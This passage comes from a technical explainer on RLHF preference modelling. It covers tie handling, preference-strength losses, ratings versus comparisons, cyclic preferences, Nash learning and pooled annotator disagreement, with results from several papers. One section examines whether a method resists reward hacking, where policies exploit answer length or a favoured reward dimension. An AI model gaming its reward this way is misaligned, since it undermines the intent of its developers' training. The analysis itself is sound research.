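|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 5% | 3.45 | 2.89 |

Discarding ties makes every estimated reward gap too large, because it removes the judgments of annotators who saw little difference between the responses. Rescaling the rewards corrects most of this error. If a developer rescales them so that the gap of 1 is correct, the gap of 3 becomes 2.81. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives gaps closer to the true ones without any rescaling, and it doesn't require a new preference model.

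In Roger Davidson's 1970 model, by contrast, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two answers' strengths. When there is no tie, the odds of preferring one answer to the other are exactly those of the Bradley-Terry model. If Davidson's model is right, discarding ties wastes data but does not bias the estimated gaps between the answers' scores. How much harm discarding ties does therefore depends on what we assume about when annotators declare a tie.

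*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) put both models into DPO and tested them on machine translation and summarisation. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, which has to treat one answer as the winner, made the models worse at these tasks. The tie-aware versions could use the same pairs without that loss. Tied pairs also kept the policies closer to the starting model. This follows from the formula, since a tie is most probable when the two implicit rewards are equal, as they are at the start of DPO training.

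Some developers forbid ties. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected judgements on two answers to each of about 10,000 prompts (this is not the Wang team that proposed the log-sigmoid reward). To stop annotators from being noncommittal, the researchers required them to say that one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other, or that neither was valid.

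The form gave annotators no way to record a tie, but some wrote in their explanations that the answers were equal. The guidelines told annotators to choose the shorter answer when two were otherwise tied. This kind of forced choice records indifference as a preference for brevity, which a reward model will then learn.

Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers scored each judgement from −3 to 3, kept the three most similar scores and averaged them. They removed the 10% of pairs whose three scores still differed by more than 2, and another 22% whose average rounded to zero. Together these rules exclude every pair on which the three remaining annotators favoured different responses. Scores of −1, −1 and 1, for example, average to −0.33, which rounds to zero, and the first rule removes any pair with a wider disagreement.

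The filter therefore makes preferences look unanimous when they are not. Suppose exactly three people judge a pair, and each independently has a 60% chance of choosing A. All three agree 28% of the time, and they choose A in 77% of those cases. Under Bradley-Terry, the inferred reward gap triples from 0.41 to 1.22. The filter triples every gap because it cubes the odds, so it changes the scale of the rewards but not their relative spacing. Under Thurstone's model, it would change the relative spacing too.

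Filtering still helped. Wang and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and measured accuracy as how often a model scored the better answer higher. Restoring the 10% of pairs with widely differing scores lowered the average accuracy over the benchmark's four categories from 93.7% to 92.7%. Their ablations did not restore the 22% whose scores averaged near zero, so the experiment does not show whether a tie-aware loss could have used those pairs.

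### How much better?

Forced choices with three levels of strength carry more information than plain choices. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) used such levels to set a margin $m$, larger for stronger preferences, inside the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l-m).$$

The winner now has to lead by more than $m$ before the loss becomes small. For a fixed $m$, this is exactly the Rao-Kupper loss for a clear win with α = $m$. In that model, the two winning probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability of a tie. Fitting this loss to data without ties therefore inflates the reward gap. If 75% of annotators choose the better answer and everyone uses the same margin, the fitted gap is 1.10 without a margin, 1.78 with a margin of 1 and 3.70 with a margin of 3.

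An ordinal model uses the levels more fully. It sets one threshold for each level and gives "slightly better" the probability

$$\sigma(d-\alpha_1)-\sigma(d-\alpha_2),$$

where α₁ is the threshold for any preference and α₂ the threshold for "better". With thresholds of 1 and 2, this label is most probable at a gap of 1.5. The margin loss keeps only the first term. It reads "slightly better" as "at least slightly better", and so it never discourages a huge gap on a pair that annotators found almost equal.

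Wang and colleagues put the preference strength outside the logarithm, using the scaled loss $-m\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$ with $m$ equal to 1, 2 or 3. This has the same effect as repeating a "much better" pair three times in the data, and it leaves the link function unchanged. If two people find A slightly better and a third finds B much better, the scaled loss favours B by three votes to two. The reward is then closer to a measure of importance than of the share of people who prefer an answer. In their data each pair had a single averaged label, so the scaling mainly gave strong preferences more influence over the network's shared weights.

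The losses also correct errors differently. The table gives the size of the push on the reward gap for a pair labelled "much better".

| Current reward gap | Plain loss | Margin loss, m = 3 | Scaled loss, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −3 (wrong) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

Much of the margin loss comes from pairs that the model already ranks correctly, while the scaled loss comes mostly from serious mistakes. Wang and colleagues suspect that high losses on correct pairs could move the model away from correct predictions. But for any single pair, the margin loss always pushes up the preferred response's score relative to the other's, so the harm would have to reach other pairs through the shared weights.

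Reward models trained from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with the plain and margin losses both reached 91.5% on RewardBench, and the one trained with the scaled loss reached 92.7%. The paper also trained policies on the same comparisons, using a DPO version of each loss. MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10, and Arena Hard measures the win rate against an older GPT-4 on 500 difficult prompts. A GPT-4 model judged the responses on both benchmarks.

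| Policy | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7% |
| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Margin DPO | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% |

Wang and colleagues call scaled DPO the best of the three, but the differences are too small to support a ranking. The standard error on AlpacaEval is about 1.7 points, and the confidence intervals on Arena Hard extend nearly 3 points either way. The search over settings also led to a KL coefficient ten times smaller for the margin and scaled versions than for plain DPO, and the policies were not compared at the same distance from the starting model. All three versions scored below the starting model on Arena Hard.

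Levels such as "better" and "much better" mean different things to different annotators. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking a comparative question instead. Given one pair in which A beat B and another in which C beat D, which preference is stronger? If it is the first, the reward gap between A and B should exceed the gap between C and D, and the loss uses the smaller gap as the margin for the larger one:

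$$-\log\sigma\big((r_A-r_B)-\text{margin}\big),\qquad \text{margin}=r_C-r_D.$$

The margin changes as the model learns, but each update treats it as a constant because the model could otherwise lower the loss by scoring D above C. In the DPO version, Chittepu and colleagues also cap the margin and calculate it with a slowly changing copy of the policy, because the loss otherwise fluctuates and can explode.

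Judgements of this kind partly address Whitfill and Slocum's objection to plain choices, because the annotator compares the two gaps directly. Two developers who disagree about which prompt matters more would now give different labels.

In the main experiment, the researchers derived the strength comparisons from scores that language models had given to answers in the UltraFeedback dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and built two comparisons for every original preference. One version of the method made each preference the stronger of a pair equally often. The other drew pairs at random, so a preference stronger than 90% of the others was the stronger of its pair nine times as often as one stronger than only 10%. Only the stronger preference in each pair trains the policy, so random sampling nearly ignores the weakest preferences.

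Equal sampling predicted held-out preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the best rival method. It even beat a margin loss that was given the true score differences. Since both methods used the same scores, this gain came from how equal sampling used them, though the new dataset was also twice as large as the original, which may have helped. Random sampling was less accurate, but its implicit reward gaps correlated better with the true ones, and it had the best overall score on RewardBench.

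The two versions also produced text of different quality. Equal sampling classified more weak preferences correctly but fewer strong ones, which Chittepu and colleagues found can lower the win rate. They recommend equal sampling when the goal is accuracy and random sampling when the goal is generation. A preference model with higher test accuracy can thus train a worse policy, because accuracy gives trivial and serious differences the same weight.

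*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single reward number for each answer with a probability distribution over ordered grades. Suppose answer A is certain to earn a 3, while B has a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 0. B wins 60% of comparisons, but A has the higher average grade, 3 to 2.4. Best-of-N would select A if the developer rewarded the average grade and B if the developer rewarded the chance of winning. With Bradley-Terry's single score, the developer doesn't see this choice, because the answer with the higher score is always more likely to win.

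### Ratings against comparisons

A developer can also ask annotators to grade each answer separately, then train a regression reward model to predict the grades by minimising squared error. This method needs no link function, because annotators report quality directly. But it assumes that the steps of the rating scale are equal, so that moving from 1 to 2 adds as much reward as moving from 3 to 4.

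Regression and Bradley-Terry models produce rewards on very different scales. Regression on ratings from 0 to 4 mostly predicts values in that range, each with a fixed meaning. The best Bradley-Terry model in Wang and colleagues' study gave RewardBench answers rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, and only differences between rewards for the same prompt were meaningful. A KL coefficient tuned for one type of reward would therefore be badly wrong for the other.

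It is hard to compare the methods fairly because most datasets contain either ratings or comparisons. HelpSteer2 has both for the same answers. Annotators rated the answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before comparing them. Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each type of label. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) used the same data with 40 smaller language models, and its conclusions appear incompatible with those of Wang and colleagues.

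| | Wang and colleagues | Ahrabian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | One, 70 billion parameters | 40, from 0.5 to 10 billion |
| Regression on five attributes, RewardBench | 92.4% | 53.9–88.1% |
| Plain Bradley-Terry, RewardBench | 91.5% | 54.5–76.1% |
| Average lead for regression | 0.9 points | 13 points |

At 70 billion parameters, regression on helpfulness alone scored slightly higher still, at 93.0%, and the scaled Bradley-Terry loss scored 92.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of method hardly matters if the loss uses all the information in the labels. In the smaller models, regression was ahead in 37 of 40 cases.

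Ahrabian and colleagues' scores do not support their suggestion that the gap narrows as base models get stronger, which would have reconciled the results. Among the five models that did best with regression, the gap averaged 20 points, more than the average across all models. The largest model, Falcon3-10B, had the widest gap, at 28 points. Regression had almost no lead on some of the weakest models, where both methods performed poorly.

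Failed training is a more likely explanation for the low Bradley-Terry scores than a mistaken assumption about the shape of a curve. Such a mistake would not stop a reward model from learning which of two very different answers is better. Yet on RewardBench's easy Chat category, Bradley-Terry scored 50.6% with Falcon3-7B and 53.1% with Falcon3-10B, hardly better than guessing. Regression scored at least 84% with every base model, and the 70-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model scored 97.5%. Ahrabian and colleagues also report much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry.

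The amount of training also differed. The regression model trained for two passes on both answers to about 10,000 prompts. The Bradley-Terry model trained for one pass on the 6,766 pairs left after ties and disagreements were removed. With batches of 64, that is roughly 625 updates for regression and 106 for Bradley-Terry. Each rated answer also provided five numbers, while each comparison provided only one choice. The 70-billion-parameter study had much the same imbalance, but its Bradley-Terry model still performed adequately, perhaps because a stronger base model needs less training to produce useful scores.

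Model selection may have widened the difference between the studies. Wang and colleagues evaluated four saved versions of each model on RewardBench and reported the best. Ahrabian and colleagues selected versions by their accuracy on a small validation set, so an unstable run was less likely to score well because of one lucky checkpoint. A better test would train models with both losses on the same answers, for the same number of updates and with several random seeds. So far, regression looks easier to train on small models with few labels, which is a practical advantage but weak evidence about how people choose.

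Ahrabian and colleagues ran these experiments mainly to measure the effect of the base model. Llama 3 models were the most common choice, used in about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024. Replacing them with the best model of similar size improved scores by 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the size group and the training method. With regression, supervised fine-tuning of the base model also raised the score, from 72.9% for the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B to 84.2% for a fine-tuned version called Tulu 3. The score then fell to 80.2% after preference training and further reinforcement learning of the base model.

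### Richer labels or a better loss?

The HelpSteer2 experiments varied the loss and the labels separately. With the comparison labels held fixed, models trained with the three DPO losses differed by at most 0.7 points on AlpacaEval and 0.3 on Arena Hard. Wang and colleagues then kept plain DPO but replaced those labels with comparisons derived from helpfulness ratings, counting the higher-rated answer as the winner. The AlpacaEval score fell from 40.4% to 32.6%, and the Arena Hard score from 52.8% to 47.7%.

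Asking annotators to compare answers directly helped more than any change in the loss. Ratings miss small differences. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time. Both sets of labels drew on the same collection of prompts and answers, but they retained different pairs, which may account for part of the improvement.

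Wang and colleagues got their best reward model by combining the methods. They first trained a regression model on the helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0% on RewardBench. Further training on the comparisons with the scaled loss raised the score to 93.7%, while the margin loss left it at 93.0% and the plain loss lowered it to 92.7%. With comparisons derived from the ratings, the scaled loss gave 92.9%. The improvement therefore required both comparisons with information that the ratings lacked and a loss that used the strength of each preference.

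The order of training also mattered, as training on comparisons first and ratings second gave only 92.2%. A Bradley-Terry model's scores can lie far outside the ratings' range of 0 to 4, so regression then starts with very large errors. Training on ratings first gives the Bradley-Terry model a sensible starting point, whereas one trained from scratch begins with a high loss. Even with the plain loss, this start added 1.2 points, the same gain that scaling the loss gave when training began from scratch.

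The model trained on all five attributes scored 0.6 points lower on RewardBench than the model trained on helpfulness alone, even though Wang and colleagues chose the weights for combining the attributes into one reward by searching for the best RewardBench score. These are small differences on a benchmark that tests only whether a model ranks two answers correctly, and the researchers used the same benchmark to select checkpoints. They also ran PPO with the reward model trained on both types of label, after extrapolating its weights to reach 94.1% on RewardBench, and with an older regression model trained on the ratings. The model trained on both produced the better policy, which scored 43.8% against 38.2% on AlpacaEval and 58.6% against 49.3% on Arena Hard. However, the older model started from Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1 and scored only 88.8% on RewardBench, so this comparison does not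 isolate the benefit of combining the two types of label.

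## What changes when preferences run in cycles?

A preference model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent a cycle, in which most annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Researchers call such preferences intransitive.

Suppose that each of the three majorities is 70% and the dataset contains equal numbers of each pair. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward. At equal rewards the model predicts 50% for every pair, so the A–B labels push A's reward up with an average weight of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the C–A labels push it down with the same weight. These cancel, as do the pushes on B and C. No other rewards fit better, because the loss has a single minimum, up to adding the same constant to all three rewards. The average loss stays at 0.693, the value for guessing, although a model that predicted 70% for each majority would reach 0.611. With equal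 rewards, the optimal KL-penalised policy is the unchanged starting model.

An uneven mix of pairs can make the problem worse. If A–B pairs are twice as common as each of the other two kinds, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A a reward 0.16 higher than C's, even though 70% of annotators prefer C to A. At β = 0.1, that gap raises the ratio of A's probability to C's to about five times its value in the starting model.

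### A policy that no rival beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the goal of high reward with a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that an annotator prefers an answer from π to one from π′. This defines a game in which two players each choose a policy and their win rates add up to 1. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can raise its win rate by changing only its own policy.

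Suppose a policy produces A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. In the 70% cycle, its win rate against a rival that always gives A is $0.5a+0.3b+0.7c$, which is at least one half only if $c\ge b$. To win at least half the time against a rival that always gives B, it needs $a\ge c$, and against one that always gives C, it needs $b\ge a$. All three conditions hold only if each probability is one third, and every rival then wins exactly half the time. If the starting model gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, Bradley-Terry training on the balanced data leaves it unchanged, and a rival that always gives C beats it 64% of the time.

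The equilibrium policy can win less often than the Bradley-Terry policy against some opponents. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. Bradley-Terry ranks A first, so with a weak KL penalty the policy nearly always gives A, which loses to C 60% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each. Against an opponent that picks the three answers equally often, always giving A wins 60% of comparisons, while the equilibrium policy wins 50%. Nash learning protects against the worst opponent, but benchmarks such as AlpacaEval may not reward that protection because they use one fixed opponent.

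Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is more stable than a reward-maximising policy. If the share of annotators who prefer A to B in the 70% cycle rises to 71%, A gets the highest reward, and if it falls to 69%, B does. Without a KL penalty, a reward-maximising policy would therefore switch from always giving A to always giving B. The equilibrium probability of each response stays within about one percentage point of a third.

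Cycles among poor answers do not affect the equilibrium. If one answer beats every other more than half the time, the equilibrium without a KL penalty always gives that answer.

Munos and colleagues point out that changing the objective can matter even without cycles. Suppose Bradley-Terry is exactly right and a developer must choose between two policies. The first earns a reward of 10 on 40% of prompts and −2 on the rest, for an average of 2.8. The second always earns 0. The first policy has the higher average reward but loses 53% of comparisons with the second.

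### Finding the equilibrium

Calandriello and colleagues give a practical algorithm called online IPO. Ordinary IPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons between answers from a policy μ. Online IPO repeats four steps:

1. Sample two answers to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Have a trained preference model choose the winner.
3. Update the policy with the same squared loss as in ordinary IPO.
4. Sample new answers from the updated policy.

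Training comes to rest when

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,p(y\succ\pi)/\beta},$$

which is the earlier IPO solution with the policy itself in place of μ. The policy is then the best reply to itself, so it is the equilibrium of a game in which both players pay a KL penalty. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the penalty also guarantees that this equilibrium is unique. Online DPO generally has a different solution. With only two answers, Calandriello and colleagues show, the two methods agree only if annotators are evenly split.

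Fresh samples matter because a good reply to one opponent may lose to another. C is the best reply to the starting model, which gives A 80% of the time. A policy trained long enough against that fixed opponent, with a weak penalty, would always give C, which loses to B 70% of the time.

Self-play without a penalty can go around the cycle, moving towards C, then B, then A. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, explain that standard self-play methods circle the equilibrium this way. Only the average of all past policies converges, and using that average would require storing many language models.

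A KL penalty stops the circling but moves the equilibrium. For the same starting model at β = 0.1, the penalised equilibrium gives A 58% of the time, B 8% and C 34%, and a rival that always gives C still wins 60% of comparisons against it. At β = 0.01, all three probabilities are within four percentage points of one third. Magnetic preference optimisation solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that this sequence reaches the equilibrium of the game without a penalty. However, the penalty no longer ties the policy to the original model, so the policy loses that protection against errors in the preference model.

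### Scoring pairs with vectors

These methods need a preference model that can represent cycles. The obvious design is a network that takes the prompt and both answers as one input. Comparing every pair of K answers then takes K(K−1)/2 passes through the network, which is 28 for 8 answers and 124,750 for 500. The prediction may also depend on which answer comes first.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with a general preference model that turns each answer into a vector and then compares the vectors. In the smallest version, each answer has two coordinates:

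$$s(y_i\succ y_j)=v_{i1}v_{j2}-v_{i2}v_{j1},\qquad P(y_i\succ y_j)=\sigma\big(s(y_i\succ y_j)\big).$$

The score $s$ is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the answers flips its sign, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. If every vector has length 1, $s$ is the sine of the angle from the first vector to the second. Placing A, B and C 120 degrees apart therefore makes each answer beat the next by the same score, 0.866. Multiplying the scores by about 0.98 reproduces the 70% cycle. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which the first coordinate is the reward and the second is the same constant for every answer.

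The full model gives each answer several pairs of coordinates. To compare two answers, it computes a score from each pair of coordinates and adds the scores, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough coordinates, the model can reproduce any table of pairwise scores. The network runs once per answer, so 500 answers take 500 passes, and comparing the resulting vectors takes almost no additional compute.

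### Does the general preference model predict better?

Zhang and colleagues built cyclic test data from UltraFeedback, which rates answers on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They made the cycles by switching criteria between comparisons. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on honesty. They trained both kinds of model from Gemma-2B on four such datasets, each with 216 to 363 examples.

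The general preference model predicted 100% of choices correctly on all four datasets. Bradley-Terry scored 50.0% on one and about 62% on the others. A model that gives each answer one score can get at most two of the three choices in a cycle right, so three of Bradley-Terry's results are close to the 67% ceiling, though Zhang and colleagues compare its performance to random guessing. They tested on the datasets used for training, but with different comparison pairs. Because the researchers built the cycles into the data, the experiment confirms only that the general preference model can represent them.

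The comparison on RewardBench used about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs for training.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General preference model, 2 coordinates | General preference model, best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.9% | 80.3% | 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6% | 91.4% | 91.9% |

The gain shrank from 7.4 points with the smaller base model to 1.3 with the larger one. With the larger model, the improvement came from the two chat categories, while accuracy on safety and reasoning fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues also used the RewardBench scores themselves to choose the best number of coordinates. RewardBench has only two answers per prompt, so it contains no cycles, and the gain must come from something else, such as the vectors being easier to train or capturing several qualities separately.

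### Better preference model or better objective?

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They combined each preference model with two self-play methods, so the effect of the preference model can be separated from that of the objective. Self-Play Preference Optimization raises an answer's probability according to its average win rate against the current policy's answers. General Preference Optimization, which they introduced, uses the average score $s$ instead, so near-unanimous preferences count for more. The table gives win rates against GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds of training. GPT-4-turbo was also the judge. In each cell, the Bradley-Terry result comes first and the general preference model's second.

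| Objective and size of preference model | Raw win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Play Preference Optimization, 2B | 42.1% → 45.6% | 40.0% → 36.1% | 2,136 → 2,498 |
| General Preference Optimization, 2B | 44.2% → 48.3% | 42.2% → 37.7% | 2,151 → 2,582 |
| Self-Play Preference Optimization, 8B | 40.9% → 41.6% | 42.6% → 39.5% | 1,948 → 2,385 |
| General Preference Optimization, 8B | 38.6% → 41.5% | 40.4% → 39.0% | 1,969 → 3,249 |

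Across all three rounds, the general preference model improved the raw win rate in all 12 comparisons but lowered the length-adjusted win rate in 10 of them. Its policies wrote longer answers, which the judge tends to favour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may give higher scores to answers that address several aspects of a prompt. The MT-Bench results give that explanation little support. After the third round, the general preference model's policies scored lower than the Bradley-Terry ones in three of four cases, and in one the score fell from 8.26 to 7.54.

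Changing only the objective had no consistent effect. With Bradley-Terry rewards, moving from Self-Play Preference Optimization to General Preference Optimization raised the length-adjusted win rate by 2.2 points at 2B and lowered it by 2.2 at 8B. In a later study, *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reward maximisation instead of self-play. They applied GRPO to an 8B Bradley-Terry reward model and got 41.9%, close to the 42.6% from Self-Play Preference Optimization.

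### Does General Preference Reinforcement Learning resist reward hacking?

Umer and colleagues argue that earlier methods waste the general preference model's structure by adding its scores together too soon. In their method, General Preference Reinforcement Learning, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and the preference model gives each answer three pairs of coordinates. For each pair, the method averages an answer's scores against the other seven, then rescales these averages across the group to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It adds the three results only after this rescaling, using the prompt's weights, and passes the total to GRPO as the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the answer's probability.

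The rescaling stops one dimension from dominating just because its scores are large. A controller also tracks how much of the variation between answers comes from each dimension. If these shares drift too far from their initial values, the controller reduces the weight of the dimension whose share has grown and raises the KL coefficient.

| Method, with an 8B preference model | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length in tokens |
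|---|---|---|
| GRPO with Bradley-Terry | 41.9% | 1,893 |
| General Preference Reinforcement Learning, one pair of coordinates | 44.2% | 1,738 |
| Three pairs, rescaled together | 52.3% | 2,104 |
| Three pairs, rescaled separately | 56.5% | 1,600 |

The full method also beat GRPO with Bradley-Terry on MT-Bench (8.33 to 7.69) and on WildBench, a test built from real user requests (38.0 to 35.4 out of 100). Both did very badly on Arena-Hard v2, where the full method won 1.3% of comparisons and GRPO with Bradley-Terry won 0.8%.

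Little of the AlpacaEval gain seems to come from representing cycles. The version with one pair of coordinates can represent a cycle of three answers, but it scored only 2.3 points above Bradley-Terry, or 1.0 above the 43.2% that Umer and colleagues report for Bradley-Terry in their ablation. Zhang and colleagues' general preference model, with the same number of coordinates, had done worse than Bradley-Terry under other training methods. The large improvement appeared when Umer and colleagues combined several dimensions with separate rescaling and the controller. The controller added 3.7 points after three epochs, but it has no effect with one pair of coordinates, because that pair always accounts for all the variation.

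A more direct test would be to train several ordinary Bradley-Terry rewards for different qualities, rescale them separately and add the same controller. Umer and colleagues did not include this baseline. They also compared the methods after the third epoch, when GRPO with Bradley-Terry was already past its peak. That run used a fixed KL coefficient of 0.01, and Fu and colleagues found that a stronger penalty than this helped. Stopping earlier or raising the coefficient might have narrowed the gap.

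Umer and colleagues' theoretical claim about reward hacking is weaker than it first appears. They consider a policy that improves on one dimension and gets worse on all the others, and prove that their method ranks a balanced policy higher if the weighted losses exceed the weighted gain. They contrast this with any single reward that already ranks the exploiting policy higher, but a single reward equal to the same weighted sum would also rank that policy lower. The proof therefore applies when the weights are right, which separate rescaling makes more likely but does not guarantee.

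The experimental evidence is more encouraging. With the controller on, the length-adjusted win rate stayed within about half a point of its peak through five epochs. Turning the controller off lowered the final score by 8.7 points with the 8B preference model and 10.9 with the 2B one. Answers also stayed short, so the method did not exploit length as Zhang and colleagues' policies may have done. But the controller detects only imbalances among the dimensions that the preference model has learned, so it cannot correct a model that overlooks factual errors or rewards a bad habit on every dimension. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that their method would amplify such biases. The scores came from a language-model judge, so the results do not rule out bad habits that the judge shares with the preference model.

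### How common are cycles?

Researchers have measured cycles mostly in language models that act as judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two GPT models compare the answers that sets of three language models gave to AlpacaEval instructions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) gives rates for three other judges on long answers to questions. The last three rows are calculations for judges whose underlying preferences contain no cycle and who decide each comparison once, independently of the others.

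| Judge | Share of triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| Coin toss | 25% |
| Bradley-Terry, 75% preferences between neighbouring answers | 11% |
| Bradley-Terry, 90% preferences between neighbouring answers | 2% |

Noise alone could produce cycle rates as high as any of those measured. GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments were close to random, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not assess the quality of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common when the three language models being compared were similar in quality, which is also when a noisy judge with consistent preferences would make the most mistakes.

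Random variation probably does not explain all the cycles, because Xu and colleagues set the judges' sampling temperature to 0 and averaged four judgements of each pair, two in each order. They found that a preference for answers in a particular position caused only some of the cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that an earlier attempt to reduce cycles with six prompt templates brought little improvement, and treats cycles as defects to remove from a judge's training data.

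Xu and colleagues found that the cycles largely disappeared when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions. Among 20 language models, GPT-4-Turbo never preferred, on average, one model to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. They then fitted Bradley-Terry scores to comparisons between every pair of models, and the resulting ranking had a 96.4% correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, up from 95.0% when they compared every model with a single baseline. A single score per model therefore worked well despite cycles in the individual judgements. This is only indirect evidence about RLHF, which has to rank answers to the same prompt.

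A real cycle can arise from pooling the preferences of people who are each consistent but have different tastes. With three answers, this happens in about 6% of possible mixes of tastes, according to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025). *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a similar explanation for cycles in a single language model's choices.

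Munos and colleagues note that whether individual people have cyclic preferences is a long-standing question in psychology. A cycle in a few human labels would not settle it, because mistakes can also produce cycles. If annotators had perfectly consistent preferences but made mistakes on 13% of comparisons, the rate estimated earlier from Fu and colleagues' data, their labels would form cycles in about 11% of sets of three answers. One label per pair, as in an RLHF dataset of that kind, is not enough to tell such mistakes from a real cycle, and the dataset may not include all three comparisons. Distinguishing a 55% majority from an even split by two standard errors takes about 400 judgements per pair, or 1,200 for a set of three answers.

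## What changes when annotators disagree?

Pooling annotators with different tastes can distort the fitted reward even when the pooled preferences contain no cycles. Suppose a large group, 80% of annotators, cares little about the differences between three answers, and a small group, the other 20%, cares a lot. Everyone follows Bradley-Terry exactly, with the utilities in the table. The last row gives the best single Bradley-Terry reward for the pooled choices, with B set to 0.

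| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group (80%) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Small group (20%) | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Average utility | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Fitted reward | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

In the large group 73% choose B over A, and in the small group almost nobody does, so 58.5% of all annotators choose B. Overall, 58.5% also choose C over B. From these shares, Bradley-Terry predicts that 66.6% choose C over A, but 70.5% do. The pooled choices don't fit Bradley-Terry, even though each annotator's choices do, because the average of the two groups' logistic curves is not itself logistic.

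That misfit is only about four percentage points, but the fitted reward reverses the order of the average utilities. An annotator's probability of choosing an answer cannot exceed 100%, so the small group's intense preferences count for little more than moderate ones would. Thurstone's model and any other symmetric link function would also put C first, because most annotators prefer C to B, B to A and C to A.

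Averaging the utilities assumes that they are on the same scale in both groups. But utilities estimated from comparisons are in units of each annotator's noise, so the small group might appear to care more than the large one only because its members judge more consistently.

### The reward follows a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. This is the average probability that an annotator prefers an answer to its rivals. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward free to take any value for each answer. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins equal its observed wins:

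$$\sum_b \sigma(\hat r_a-\hat r_b)=\sum_b p(a\succ b).$$

The left side rises with $\hat r_a$, so the answer that wins more often gets the higher reward.

The Borda count is a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, although three of the five prefer blue to either alternative. If each pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry scores red 0.31 above blue, and Thurstone's model also ranks red first.

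An option that a majority prefers to each of the others, like blue here, is called a Condorcet winner. Nash learning without a KL penalty always picks it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the equilibrium of Nash learning is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, if indifferent annotators pick at random.

They tested this on Gemma 2 2B with 2,048 synthetic comparisons from the five-person population. A policy trained with PPO on a fitted reward nearly always answered red, while one trained by self-play nearly always answered blue. With green removed, both answered blue. Under reward maximisation, adding green, which nobody ranked first, therefore changed the winner from blue to red. The experiment confirms the theory, but it used a single prompt and three one-word answers, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen in real data.

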